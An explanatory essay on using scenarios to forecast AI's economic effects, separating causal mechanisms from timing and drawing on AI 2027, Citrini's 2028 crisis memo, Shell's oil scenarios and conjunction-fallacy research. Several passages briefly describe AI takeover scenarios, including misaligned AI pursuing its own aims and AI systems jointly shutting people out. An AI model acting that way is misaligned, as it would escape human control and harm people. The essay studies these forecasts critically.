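# Using concrete scenarios to forecast AI-driven economic change: mechanisms versus timing

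## What are scenario forecasts, and what separates mechanism from timing?

A scenario describes a course of future events, with or without dates and probabilities. A scenario forecast is a scenario meant as a guess at what will happen, not only as something to think about. Military planners have written scenarios since the 1950s, and corporate planners took up the method about a decade later. More recently, people who study artificial intelligence (AI) have used scenarios to describe what the technology might do to jobs, wages and growth.

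In a simple economic scenario about AI, agents (programs that carry out multi-step tasks on their own) get better, so firms hire fewer people, wages fall, and households spend less. That chain has no numbers or dates, but published scenarios usually add both. Suppose, using invented figures, that agents can do most of a junior accountant's work by the end of 2027, and that firms then cut junior hiring by a third over two years. A reader now has four claims to accept or reject.

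| Claim | In the example | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Better agents lead firms to hire fewer juniors | Firms that use agents hire as many juniors as similar firms that don't |
| Size | Hiring falls by a third | Hiring falls, but by 5 percent |
| Speed | The fall takes two years | The same fall takes ten years |
| Date | Agents reach the required level by the end of 2027 | They reach it in 2033 |

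A mechanism is a claim that one change would cause another under stated conditions. If cheaper accounting leads firms to buy far more of it, better agents could leave junior hiring flat or even raise it, so anyone who predicts a fall should explain how demand would respond. Timing is the date when an event happens or something crosses a threshold. Speed is how much changes per unit of time once the process is under way. A change that begins in 2040 could finish in two years, and one that begins this year could take forty, but people often confuse timing with speed when they talk about "fast" AI progress.

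Size matters especially when the chain closes into a loop, as when lower spending pushes firms to save money by buying even more agents. The feedback gain is the size of each round of an effect as a fraction of the round before. With a gain of 0.5, an initial 1 percent fall in spending leads to further falls of 0.5 percent, 0.25 percent and so on, for a total of 2 percent. With a gain of one or more, the total effect grows without limit. Two economists who agree on every causal link can therefore still disagree, for reasons unrelated to timing, about whether the result is a bad year or a collapse. The effect can also be held down by a bottleneck, which is a scarce input or task that limits total output however cheap the other inputs become. An example is an audit that needs a licensed person's signature.

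Forecasters usually remove calendar dates from a scenario by making a conditional forecast, which predicts an outcome on the assumption that some other event has happened. "If agents can do most junior accounting work, junior hiring will be a third lower two years later" specifies how much hiring will fall and how quickly, but not in which year. The effect may still depend on the year, because the workforce and the law will be different in 2040 than in 2027. For scenarios that include dates, the pace multiplier measures the timing error by dividing the actual speed of progress by the predicted speed. If a year's worth of predicted progress takes 18 months, the multiplier is about 0.67. This shows that progress was slower than predicted, but it is little evidence about whether better agents reduce hiring.

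### Capability, diffusion and economic change

Better AI agents and lower household spending would not arrive in the same year. Capability is what an AI system can do, whether or not anyone uses it for that. Diffusion is the spread of a technology into use by firms and households. Measurable changes in productivity, employment and wages across the economy are a third stage, which has its own date. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the think tank RAND mostly drafted by language models and checked by the researchers, attributes much of the apparent disagreement among forecasters to the fact that they are dating different stages. For example, a computer scientist who expects human-level AI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on labour until 2045 can both be right.

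Sarma and colleagues give evidence that the gaps could be long or short. They cite research on the electrification of American factories, where productivity gains across the sector came two to four decades after the first adoption. They contrast this with the speed of software, with ChatGPT reaching 100 million users within two months, and the possibility that capable AI systems will help with their own deployment. The ChatGPT figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because it measures how quickly people started to use a product, while the factory figure measures how long firms took to get more output from a technology they already had. Firms could still be slow to reorganise work even if people sign up quickly.

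Differing definitions widen the spread of forecast dates further. Sarma and colleagues define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as systems that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level. Other forecasters require systems to match the best human professionals, or define their target by its effects, such as a tenfold acceleration of economic growth. Sarma and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of AI researchers in which the median date for an even chance of "high-level machine intelligence" was 2047, and for the full automation of labour it was 2116. Part of that 69-year gap may be the time AI needs to spread through the economy, but part probably comes from the wording, since framing a question differently can move answers by 10 to 15 years even when the definition stays the same.

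AI capability has advanced quickly. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, estimates how long a task would take a skilled person if a model can complete it half the time. Sarma and colleagues give METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, as nearly five hours. By May 2026, METR's tracker, "Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models", listed a newer Anthropic model, Claude Mythos Preview, at 16 hours or more, the limit of what METR's tasks can measure reliably. The RAND researchers describe AI in early 2026 as increasingly embedded in search, productivity tools, logistics and national security, but this wider use doesn't establish what has happened to payrolls.

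The stages matter to anyone acting on a forecast. A trigger is an observable event, chosen in advance, that starts a review or an action. Sarma and colleagues would tie safety and security measures to capability, because a dangerous system can do harm before many people use it. They think governments can base workforce policy on observed effects such as displacement. One trigger they propose for rethinking long timelines is AI completing several-week software projects on its own.

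### Four purposes a scenario can serve

Some scenarios are a single best guess. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) tells a month-by-month story in which AI speeds up AI research, and its stated goal is predictive accuracy. In *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), an episode of the AXRP podcast, Lifland said that people often claimed an AI takeover could happen but didn't work out what one would look like, and that the team wanted to fill this gap. On the Lawfare podcast, Kokotajlo called the work a "scenario forecast", meaning one of many possible futures, but the one the team thought most likely. When the writer Jasmine Sun asked him how it differed from speculative fiction, he answered that fiction aims to entertain or to prove a point, whereas he was trying to guess what would happen.

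A note added to *AI 2027* in November 2025 gives 2027 as the modal forecast for AGI, meaning the single most likely year, and places the median forecasts somewhat later. A forecaster might give 2027 a 20 percent chance, more than any other year, and still put most of the probability after 2028. A scenario set in the modal year would then be more likely to prove too early than too late. *AI 2027* also says that AI's progress during 2027, from doing most of a research engineer's job to surpassing people at every task, could plausibly go about five times slower or faster. On that estimate, takeoff, the period in which AI goes from automating AI research to far exceeding human ability, could last a few months or several years.

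A thought experiment makes a weaker claim than a forecast. *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis* (2026), by the small investment research firm Citrini Research, opens by calling itself "a scenario, not a prediction" and aims to model a possibility that few people had explored. It is written as a memo from June 2028, by which time, as Fortune (2026) summarised it, the S&P 500 has fallen 38 percent and unemployment has reached 10.2 percent because AI has displaced office workers. Some readers treated it as a prediction anyway. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn't Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggested that the essay had helped cause that week's dip in the market, and the trading firm Citadel Securities published a rebuttal. Precise figures and a date make a thought experiment easy to mistake for a forecast, even with a disclaimer.

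Other authors write several contrasting futures so that a government can test a policy against all of them. *The future of AI*, by the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, has five scenarios with two endings each. The scenarios differ mainly in whether AI automates AI research or progress levels off, and whether one developer dominates. In "Plateau", for example, the two endings share a history up to 2027, when the leading company gambles on one enormous training run. In one ending the run disappoints and investment collapses, and in the other it works and rivals soon copy it.

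To build the set, CFG started from 25 factors, kept nine, and treated each as a yes-or-no question, such as whether AI could make the whole process of AI research at least three times faster. This gave 512 possible combinations. The team discarded those it judged inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant and grouped the rest. It left job losses and rapid public uptake out of the nine because it considered both largely dependent on what AI systems can do. That simplification is reasonable for a study of AI governance, but it assumes an answer to much of the economic question. The scenarios do not independently vary whether capable AI could go unused for a decade, or whether it could spread widely without raising unemployment.

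A scenario can also be the premise of a conditional forecast. Researchers write a short description of what AI can do by a given year, ask survey respondents to suppose that it is true, and then ask them to forecast growth, wages or employment. Respondents don't have to believe the description, which makes this method the most direct attempt to collect opinions about mechanisms without also collecting opinions about AI timelines. Its main weakness is that two respondents may imagine quite different AI systems from the same description.

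### Kahn, Wack and the origins of scenario planning

Herman Kahn and his colleagues at RAND began to use scenarios for planning in the 1950s. *Should Probabilities Be Used with Scenarios* (Millett, 2009) reports that Kahn laid out alternative paths to a nuclear war with the Soviet Union and persuaded the US Air Force that different sequences of events could end very differently. He did not assign probabilities to these paths because he did not regard them as forecasts. *The Use of Scenarios*, from the Hudson Institute, which Kahn later founded, describes a scenario as a hypothetical sequence of events that could plausibly lead to a given situation, not as a predictive device. Critics had complained that such stories might be divorced from reality, and the institute replied that nobody can check a story against a reality that hasn't happened yet.

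Pierre Wack, a French planner at the oil company Royal Dutch/Shell, brought the method to business. His work on oil in the early 1970s is probably the clearest historical case of a forecaster getting the mechanism right and the date wrong.

Wack (1985), in *Scenarios*, describes how his team asked what each oil-producing country would want. Saudi Arabia had huge reserves but could not usefully spend the revenue from pumping much more, and inflation would erode money in the bank but not oil in the ground. Iran could spend the money, but its reserves would start to shrink within the decade, so it had reason to prefer higher prices to higher output. Meanwhile, the importing countries needed more oil every year and spare capacity was running out. The planners concluded from this that producers would hold back supply and prices would jump. In September 1972 they predicted that the disruption would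 come in 1975, when a price agreement was due for renegotiation, but it came in the autumn of 1973.

By their 1973 scenarios, Shell's planners no longer claimed to know when the oil shock would come. Wack writes that they also did not know how high prices would go or how governments would react, only that the shock would happen. He named two things that could delay it: a new oil region on the scale of the Middle East in a country able to spend the income, or consuming countries seizing the producers. To find out how much the date mattered, the team added two "phantom" scenarios, in which the shock arrived five years late and 15 years late. Shell needed about five years to bring a new facility into service and 15 to pay it off. The phantom scenarios let managers estimate how much they would regret preparing too early.

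Wack's main aim was to change how managers thought. After the 1972 presentations he found that no more than a third of Shell's important decision centres were acting on them, so he set out to challenge the managers' assumption that demand for oil would grow smoothly for ever. His evidence that this worked is weaker than the fame of the case suggests. He led the team, he was writing 12 years later, and he says the embargo of October 1973 convinced the managers who still had doubts.

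Wack did make some use of probabilities, although Millett reports that he insisted on keeping them out of scenarios. He calls the family of futures with a supply shock the most likely outcome. He dismisses a rival scenario of plentiful oil partly because Shell's geologists gave each region a 30 percent chance of yielding enough new reserves and saw only a very small chance that all of them would.

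### How scored forecasts differ

A probability forecaster starts with a question narrow enough to settle later, such as whether US unemployment will exceed 10 percent in any month before July 2028. One common scoring rule, the Brier score, is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. If unemployment stays below 10 percent, a forecast of 80 percent scores 0.64 and a forecast of 20 percent scores 0.04. Over many questions, one can also check calibration, or whether the events a forecaster rates at 80 percent happen about 80 percent of the time. A scenario without probabilities can't be scored this way.

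The record of such forecasts on AI is mixed. Sarma and colleagues say Metaculus, a site that pools many users' predictions, has been well calibrated on resolved questions, but they doubt that this carries over to unprecedented events. Convergence Analysis, a research group that recommends scenario planning alongside forecasting, cites a study of a 2019 tournament on AI progress in which Metaculus only narrowly beat chance. A separate study of other AI questions reported better results.

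Millett argues that scenario writers should use probabilities where an organisation has the time and inclination to use them. He draws on more than 100 projects, mostly at the research organisation Battelle and his own consultancy, so he had a stake in the answer. His best argument is that managers are supposed to treat all scenarios as equally likely but drift towards those that suit them, and having to state a probability reveals their assumptions. Battelle's method used up to 24 factors, each with two to four possible outcomes by a target year. Experts gave every outcome a starting probability and estimated how much each outcome would raise or lower the chance of the others. A computer program then adjusted the starting probabilities to fit these estimates.

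Those two sets of numbers come close to the distinction between timing and mechanism. Take A to be "agents can do most junior accounting work by 2028" and B to be "junior hiring is a third lower by 2030". The probability of B is then

P(B) = P(B if A) × P(A) + P(B if not A) × P(not A).

Suppose one forecaster gives A a 30 percent chance but expects it to reduce hiring sharply, with a 60 percent chance of B if A happens. Another gives A a 75 percent chance and B only 30 percent if A happens. Both give B a 10 percent chance without A. Both forecasts for B therefore come to 25 percent and will get the same score in 2030, although the forecasters disagree about both the date and the effect. Asking separately for the probability of B if A happens would expose the disagreement.

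However, it would not fully isolate the mechanism. If agents reach that level by 2028, there will probably also be very heavy investment in data centres, which could affect hiring too. If A does not happen by 2028, nobody can score the forecasts that assumed it.

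## What can a detailed scenario teach if it is almost certain to be wrong?

Adding an event to a scenario can never make the scenario more likely, because every future that contains events A and B also contains A. This is the conjunction rule of probability theory. If agents have a 30 percent chance of doing most junior accounting work by 2028, the chance that they do so and that junior hiring falls by a third is at most 30 percent. Published AI scenarios contain far more than two events, so even a very good one will probably be wrong about something.

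Suppose a scenario has six steps, each with an 80 percent chance of happening. If the steps are independent, or if each 80 percent already assumes that the earlier steps have happened, the chance that all six happen is 0.8⁶, or about 26 percent. Now suppose the scenario also gives each step a date, and each step that happens has a 60 percent chance of being on schedule. If the delays are independent, the chance that all six steps happen on schedule is (0.8 × 0.6)⁶, or about 1 percent. If instead one common factor, such as the pace of AI research, either keeps all six on schedule or makes all six late, the 60 percent applies only once, and the chance is 0.8⁶ × 0.6, or about 16 percent.

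| Outcome | Delays unrelated | One factor sets all delays |
|---|---|---|
| All six steps happen, all on schedule | 1% | 16% |
| All six steps happen, but at least one date is wrong | 25% | 10% |
| At least one step never happens | 74% | 74% |

The correlation between delays also affects how a reader should revise the scenario when the first date passes and nothing has happened. If a common factor sets the speed, the reader can estimate the pace multiplier from the early steps and move all the later dates by the same proportion. If the delays are unrelated, the reader can't use a late first step to predict the timing of the others, and the steps may even arrive in a different order. The causal story could then be wrong as well as the timetable. For example, a law requiring human accountants to sign off on accounts might pass before the layoffs that the author expected to provoke it, and so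 prevent them.

Most scenarios probably lie between these two cases. Steps in AI research share inputs such as chips and researchers, so they will tend to be delayed together, while elections and court cases have separate schedules. An author who says which steps should be delayed together gives readers a way to update the story that they wouldn't get from a list of dates alone.

### How a plausible story distorts judgement

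People often break the conjunction rule, especially when the added detail makes a story more coherent. In an experiment reported in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1983), 142 undergraduates read about Linda, a bright, outspoken 31-year-old who had cared deeply about discrimination and social justice as a student. They then chose which was more probable, that Linda was a bank teller or that she was a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. The second option was chosen by 85 percent, although every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Tversky and Kahneman argued that people were judging how well each statement resembled Linda. Statistical training helped only partly. When people rated the two statements on a scale instead, 82 percent of undergraduates made the mistake, as did 36 percent of graduate students who had taken several statistics courses.

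A causal link can have the same effect as a resemblance, and causal links are more relevant to scenarios. Tversky and Kahneman told students about a man picked at random from a health survey. Fifty-eight percent thought it more probable that he was over 55 and had had a heart attack than that he had had a heart attack. Age is a plausible cause of heart attacks. When the researchers removed that link by assigning the age to a second, unrelated man, the share who made the error fell to 29 percent.

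The two psychologists also tested the effect on forecasts. They questioned 245 students in April 1982 and 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July. Most of the people in Istanbul were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. Half of each group estimated the chance of an outcome in 1983, and the other half estimated the chance of the same outcome together with a possible cause.

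| Respondents | Outcome alone | Outcome with a cause |
|---|---|---|
| Students | A flood in North America drowns over 1,000 people: 2.2% | An earthquake in California causes a flood that drowns over 1,000 people: 3.1% |
| Forecasters | The US and the Soviet Union suspend diplomatic relations: 0.14% | Russia invades Poland, and the two countries suspend relations: 0.47% |
| Forecasters | US oil consumption falls by 30 percent: 0.22% | Oil prices rise dramatically, and US consumption falls by 30 percent: 0.36% |

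On average (geometric mean), the forecasters rated the diplomatic break with an invasion more than three times as likely as the break alone, although both events together cannot be more likely than the break alone.

However, each forecaster saw only one version, so none of them contradicted themselves. The people who read about Poland may have learned of a route to a diplomatic break that the others had overlooked. In that case, the low estimate for the break alone was the worse error. This reading fits Tversky and Kahneman's suggestion that the gap was smaller on the oil question because a large fall in oil consumption already makes people think of a price rise, so mentioning one adds less. The experiment shows that the two averages can't both be right, but not which of them to correct.

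Someone who finishes *AI 2027* more worried about AI may have noticed a danger for the first time or may have been persuaded by good storytelling, and would probably feel the same either way. One check is to make the probabilities consistent. A reader who gives the full story a 10 percent chance must give its ending at least 10 percent, and any increase in that ending's probability must be matched by an equal total decrease across the other possible endings.

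The psychologist Philip Tetlock found that people don't do this bookkeeping on their own. For his book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he had political experts imagine in increasing detail how Canada might break up, and he ran a similar exercise on the Japanese economy. According to a post on the economics site Econlib (2006), the experts' probabilities added up to about 100 percent before the exercise. Afterwards, the average total for the possible futures of Canada was 158 percent. The experts had found each story more believable as they thought about it, but had not lowered the probabilities of the others to match.

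Dividing every number by 1.58 would bring the total back to 100 percent and lower a 40 percent rating to about 25 percent. But this assumes the exercise inflated every probability in the same proportion. Steve LeCompte writes in his review of *Expert Political Judgment* that imagining a scenario raised its judged likelihood more when it involved change than when it kept the status quo, and that extra detail added to the inflation. Since most AI scenarios are detailed stories about change, readers should expect to overestimate how likely they are.

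The exercise also seems to have made the experts less accurate, because they raised their probabilities for events that did not happen, although LeCompte describes the evidence on accuracy as limited. The effect was largest for those Tetlock calls foxes, who draw on many ideas and readily change their minds. Foxes usually forecast better than "hedgehogs", who apply one big theory to everything, but in this exercise the hedgehogs dismissed the odder possibilities. When the experts learned that their numbers made no sense, hedgehogs tended to return to their original estimates, while foxes moved towards the relative probabilities from the exercise. Open-minded specialists may therefore be most at risk of taking a good scenario too seriously.

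A later experiment by Mellers, Ungar, Tetlock and colleagues, reported in *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (2014), gives a more favourable result. They randomly assigned forecasters to scenario training, probability training or neither. Each course took about 45 minutes. Scenario training taught people to generate more possible futures and use decision trees, but also warned them against overpredicting change and assigning probabilities that add up to more than 100 percent. Probability training taught them to look at how often similar events had happened before and to average several estimates.

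In the first year, people with scenario training were slightly more accurate than people with none, and people with probability training were slightly more accurate still. Among people working alone on questions open for at least a month, the average Brier score for forecasts in the first week was 0.44 without training, 0.41 with scenario training and 0.40 with probability training. (This version of the score adds up the errors for every possible outcome, so it runs from 0 to 2.) For forecasts in the middle two weeks, people working alone scored 0.40 with scenario training or none, and 0.36 with probability training. Imagining futures may therefore help if people also keep their probabilities consistent. But the average question was open for only about 100 days, and taking a 45-minute course is very different from writing a scenario that covers several years.

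### Families, endpoints and branches

In *forecasts vs. fiction*, his interview with Sun, Kokotajlo said that the chance of *AI 2027* happening exactly as written is extremely small, and that every added claim makes it smaller. He still expects events to broadly resemble the scenario. On this view, a scenario is one of many similar futures, which together can be much more likely than any one of them. In the six-step example, ignoring the dates raises the chance from between 1 and 16 percent to 26 percent. If three of the steps also don't matter, it rises to 51 percent.

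Some details are clearly unimportant. *AI 2027* has Vice President Vance winning the 2028 election, but Kokotajlo told Sun that none of the people the team asked really knew who would win, and that readers shouldn't make much of it. In an earlier draft, SB 1047, a California AI safety bill, became law, which never happened. Few people would reject the main argument because of either detail. But a reader can't tell from the story which details the authors would give up. The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, admits this in *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy*. The group adds that a narrative doesn't distinguish what its authors are sure of from what they guessed, because putting percentages in the middle of a story is awkward. The team used footnotes and supplements to make that distinction.

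The reply that a scenario represents a family of similar futures is convincing only if the author defines the family in advance. Otherwise almost any future could count as similar enough. LeCompte lists seven excuses that Tetlock's experts made for failed forecasts, and one was that the forecast was right except for its timing. An author who drops the dates after they have passed may be making the same excuse. It would be better to commit early to undated claims that could still fail. For example, "AI will do most AI research before it does most office work" rules out many futures.

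Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares give a different defence. Their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, includes a story in which an AI called Sable destroys humanity. In *Why did you pick this setup?*, on the book's website, they agree that every detail is another chance to be wrong. But they claim that almost all paths lead to the same endpoint, so it can be predicted without knowing the path.

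The argument is valid as a matter of probability. The chance of an endpoint is the chance of each path multiplied by the chance of the endpoint if the world takes that path, added up over all the paths:

P(endpoint) = Σ P(path) × P(endpoint if path).

Suppose there are 20 possible paths, each with a 5 percent chance of occurring and, if it occurs, a 90 percent chance of ending in catastrophe. The overall chance of catastrophe is then 90 percent, although no single story of catastrophe has more than a 4.5 percent chance of coming true. Someone who read the stories one at a time and dismissed each as far-fetched would badly underestimate the risk. Tversky and Kahneman describe this kind of bias. People who judge by scenarios think an outcome that needs a series of likely steps, such as the success of a careful plan, is more likely than an equally probable outcome that can happen in many unlikely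 ways, such as the plan's failure.

The disagreement is about the 90 percent. Yudkowsky and Soares sketch three other ways their story could have begun. In one, a breakthrough in memory or learning produces much more general AI. In another, progress stalls for years until somebody finds a better algorithm. In the third, there is no breakthrough, and AI gradually spreads through the economy until one day AI systems acting together could shut people out. These paths differ greatly in timing and speed, but they all assume that developers fail to give AI the aims they intended and that AI becomes powerful enough to act on its own aims. If there were only a 50 percent chance that both assumptions were true, and catastrophe required both, the chance of catastrophe in the example would fall to 45 percent. Adding a hundred more stories that rely on the same assumptions would not change this.

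Yudkowsky and Soares seem to recognise the point, since they write that their case rests on the arguments in the first part of the book, not on the story. They invite anyone who disagrees to write an equally detailed story in which things go well. In their experience, such stories make AI either unrealistically weak or unrealistically easy to align (to give the aims its developers intend). The challenge is fair, but they are also the ones judging what is unrealistic. They also say they began the story as soon as possible because the near future is easier to write about, so its early start is not a forecast.

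Economists can argue in the same way. One might claim that wages will eventually fall whichever jobs AI takes over first. To support that claim, the economist would have to explain why no bottleneck would keep human work valuable on any of the likely paths, and ten stories about ten industries would not explain that.

Kokotajlo's remedy for false certainty is to write more branches. *AI 2027* splits near the end into a version where the AI race continues and one where it slows down, and when he spoke to Sun the team was working on two more. He also hoped that other people would contribute, but a contest for new scenarios drew only about 15 entries, most of which he thought were poor. More branches should make readers less attached to any one of them, but would not necessarily make readers' probabilities more accurate. Thinking about many branches led Tetlock's experts to give probabilities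 that added up to 158 percent. The probabilities for a set of scenarios must add up to 100 percent, including a share for all the futures nobody has written down, which are easy to neglect because they have no story.

Some forecasters dislike detailed scenarios because they think possible futures get harder to map the further ahead one looks, and that a long scenario suggests a confidence in one model of the world that nobody should have. They could instead give probabilities for different unemployment rates in 2030 without describing how the economy gets there. The tournament gives them some support, since probability training worked better than practice at imagining futures.

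Kokotajlo also thinks the future is uncertain, so the dispute is about whether it helps to describe one possible future in detail. A cloud of possible futures seems better for stating how likely high unemployment is, but a scenario can reveal disagreements about mechanisms that a single probability hides. Two forecasters both gave a fall in junior hiring a 25 percent chance, but they disagreed about how firms would behave. If each wrote a scenario, they might discover that one assumes firms will lay people off and the other assumes firms will take on more clients.

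### What the AI 2027 team learned by writing

Kokotajlo also thinks writing a scenario teaches the writer something. His earlier scenario, *What 2026 Looks Like* (2021), took him roughly two months of half-time work. *AI 2027* took about five people more than half a year of full-time work. He and Lifland started it, and others joined later. They wrote one period at a time, beginning with the end of 2024, and asked at each stage what would follow. When they reached the most extreme parts of 2027, they paused to play war games, in which each player takes the role of someone such as the president and pursues that person's goals. They considered turning one of the games directly into the scenario, but instead wrote their own and borrowed ideas from the games.

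The team circulated a draft at the end of December 2024, and more than 100 people commented on it, including some from Washington think tanks and congressional offices. The team spent the next couple of months responding to them, while the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the text to make it more engaging. Such comments can catch a weak causal step. Better prose may well make readers think a forecast is more likely, even though it can't make the forecast more accurate.

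Kokotajlo gave Sun three examples of ideas that he or the team came across in this way:

- While writing *What 2026 Looks Like*, he realised that people would ask chatbots about their feelings and opinions. He guessed that companies would train the chatbots to give dull, approved answers, and that users would then demand more personality.
- In an unpublished scenario from his time at OpenAI, he noticed that once one company pulls ahead, rivals a few months behind have a new reason to call for safety regulation.
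- In one of the war games, players asked very capable AI systems to invent a reliable lie detector for people. The US and China could then question each other's leaders every day about whether they were cheating on a treaty, which made a treaty much more practical. The president also used the device to test his own officials' loyalty, and this led to a coup and a countercoup.

All three ideas concern how people would respond if something else happened, and none depends on a date. Writing a scenario step by step seems well suited to finding mechanisms, because the writer has to keep asking who would want to do what next. It is much less useful for timing, because writing a paragraph set in March 2027 doesn't show whether its events will take a month or three years.

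An idea found in this way is still only a hypothesis. The writer works only from what she already believes, so any evidence for the idea existed before she started. In the lie detector game, the players judged that such a device was probably possible, but they didn't test one. If ten more games had ended in a coup, this would have shown that the premise tends to lead these players to a coup, but not that the machine could work or that real officials would submit to it.

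Evidence for a scenario's claims has to come from outside the scenario. To test the idea that lagging AI companies ask for regulation more often than leaders do, a researcher could compare what each company says about regulation when it is ahead and when it is behind. The idea would look weak if companies kept the same position as their rank changed, or if leaders asked for regulation as often as their rivals did.

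Someone writing a scenario can also ask where each specific detail came from, a question that *Burdensome Details* puts to futurists. Some details will come from a trend or a known incentive, and others will be there because the story needed something to happen at that point. The AI Futures Project warns that people who have described a scenario in painstaking detail may overestimate its likelihood because they now find it easier to imagine than the ones they didn't write. If they write down a probability before starting, they can at least see whether their estimate rises as they work and whether they have learned anything that justifies the change.

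### Testing a policy by writing it out

Writing a scenario can sometimes establish more than a hypothesis. If a writer finds that two of her assumptions can't both be true, she knows without any data that at least one is false.

While preparing a scenario about what the US government should do, the AI Futures Project wanted the US and China to agree to pause AI development before either had AI that could outperform the best human programmers. The team then realised that a robust agreement would be much harder if neither side could check that the other was complying, and that much of the technology for checking did not exist. It added an earlier crash programme to develop that technology, which also changed the policies it was recommending in the present. Writing the scenario had revealed a real gap in the plan, even though how long such a programme would take remains a guess.

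The AI Futures Project calls this method scenario scrutiny. Someone making a proposal tries to write a plausible story in which the proposal makes the world better, and keeps asking what happens next. The writer should also ask whether everyone in the story has already taken the actions that best serve their own interests. If a government in the story signs a treaty it would gain from breaking, the writer has to explain why it complies.

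One proposal the group examines is retraining people who lose their jobs to AI. The usual argument is that workers displaced by earlier automation found new kinds of work, and that governments can help people do so again. The group tests this by imagining a world where AI can do all knowledge work. Office workers might move to manual jobs, or to jobs where customers want a human. The group then asks whether there are enough of these jobs, how soon automated researchers would build robots that can do the manual ones, and what the companies renting out AI labour would have an incentive to do. It concludes that retraining is a bad proposal, because this kind of AI could also do the jobs that people retrain for.

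Whether retraining is worthwhile depends on how soon robots can do the new job and how many openings there are. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an office worker needs two years to retrain as an electrician. If robots can do electrical work three years after AI takes over office jobs, she gets one year of employment. If robots take 15 years, she gets 13, which could easily be worth the cost of the course. But if ten million people retrain for two million jobs, most of them won't get one, however slowly robots improve.

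The exercise is still useful because it turns a loose comparison with the past into two questions researchers can study: how long is the gap between automating office work and automating manual work, and how many extra workers could the remaining jobs absorb? Neither question depends on when AI takes over office work. The opening premise also matters. If AI could do only half the tasks in a typical office job, retraining might mean learning to do the other half well, and the group's objection would not apply.

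The AI Futures Project's treatment of AI liability, which would make developers pay for the harm their systems cause, shows how much the choice of scenario matters. In *AI 2027*, the leading American company has an AI system that may be pursuing its own aims, and a Chinese rival is two months behind, so the threat of a lawsuit would probably not decide what the company does next. But the group concedes that liability could work if the main danger is people misusing AI, because courts would still be there to make companies pay.

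A government that tested every proposal against the same scenario would end up with policies that suit that scenario, whether or not it is likely. The AI Futures Project calls relying too heavily on one scenario perhaps the biggest risk of writing one, and it recommends policies that would also work in many other plausible futures. It treats a story in which the policy succeeds as a minimum requirement, much as a builder has to submit a blueprint to be considered for a contract. Failure to write such a story should count against a proposal, but not decisively, since the writer may have missed a way for the policy to work.

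A reader of the group's post objected to the test of incentives, saying that governments often act out of pride or on a whim, and gave recent American tariffs as an example. The group lets people in a scenario act against their own interests if the author explains why. That rule is sensible for a story, but it gives the author no way to predict which leaders will do so.

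## Does the 2028 crisis scenario hold up once its dates are removed?

Citrini Research published its essay on 22 February 2026 with Alap Shah, who contributed the idea. They called it "a scenario, not a prediction" and wrote near the end that they were certain some of it would not happen. They were equally certain that machine intelligence would keep accelerating and that human intelligence would lose some of its market value. A missed date therefore weakens their claims far less than a broken causal link would.

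### From coding agents to mortgages

The story starts in late 2025, when AI agents become good enough at coding that a competent developer can copy the core of a mid-sized software product in weeks. Large companies rent much of their software by subscription, often paying per employee. By the summer of 2026, their buyers can threaten to replace a supplier's software with something built with AI, and one buyer who does this gets a 30 percent discount. Software companies also lose money when their customers lay people off, because a customer that cuts 15 percent of its staff cancels 15 percent of its licences. To protect their profits, the software companies lay off staff too, and spend the savings on AI.

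The price cuts don't require AI to be as good as Citrini assumes, because a customer only has to convince the salesperson that it might build its own version. A commenter under the essay, who claimed to work on cloud and AI at a large technology company, thought Citrini overrated AI's coding ability but found this part of the argument valuable.

Other office work follows. By early 2027, AI shopping agents compare prices, renegotiate subscriptions and look for ways around card fees, so businesses that rely on customers' inertia lose revenue. The usual commission for a home buyer's agent falls from 2.5–3 percent to under 1 percent. In Citrini's figures, white-collar workers hold half of all American jobs and account for about three quarters of discretionary spending. A product manager who earned $180,000 loses her job, spends six months looking for another and ends up earning $45,000 as an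 Uber driver. More people like her taking such work pushes down pay for those already doing it. People who still have office jobs save more in case they are next. Companies that sell to consumers respond to weaker sales by buying more AI.

The trouble then reaches lenders. Private credit, loans that investment funds make directly to companies, has grown to more than $2.5 trillion, and much of it went to software companies on the assumption that their subscribers would stay. In September 2027 Zendesk, which makes customer service software, breaks the terms of a $5 billion loan, and its lenders mark the loan down to 58 cents on the dollar. Unlike a bank's depositors, investors in these funds can't all demand their money back at once. But the fund managers also own life insurers, which have put households' retirement savings into similar loans. Regulators tell the insurers to hold more capital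 against these loans, so the insurers must raise money or sell assets in a falling market, and in November 2027 the market crashes.

Mortgages come last in the scenario. Americans owe about $13 trillion on their homes, and lenders assumed that borrowers would keep roughly their present incomes. By June 2028, San Francisco home prices have fallen 11 percent in a year and more borrowers are missing payments, but Citrini presents a full mortgage crisis only as a possibility. Unemployment is 10.2 percent, and the S&P 500 is 38 percent below its October 2026 peak. Labour's share of GDP, which Citrini says took 50 years to fall from 64 to 56 percent, has fallen another ten points to 46 percent in four years, about 16 times as fast.

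Without its dates, the 2028 crisis scenario becomes the claim that if AI can do most office work much more cheaply than people can, layoffs will reduce spending enough to cause further layoffs, and the losses will spread to lenders and homeowners.

### The market reaction

The social media post that launched the essay got 19 million views in a day, according to Axios' *The AI doom-and-gloom scenario captivating Wall Street*. Some coverage omitted the disclaimer. For example, the headline of Invezz's *Citrini research* (2026) presented a 38 percent drop in the S&P 500 by June 2028 as Citrini's forecast.

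Bloomberg was probably right to call the essay only a possible, partial cause of that week's market dip, since worries about AI had already been causing selloffs for about a year. Bloomberg's *ServiceNow Strong Results Overshadowed by AI Disruption Fear* (2026) reported that ServiceNow, a large seller of business software, failed to calm investors in January with a sales forecast that beat analysts' expectations. An essay about AI ruining software companies could frighten investors, but their existing fear could also be why it spread widely.

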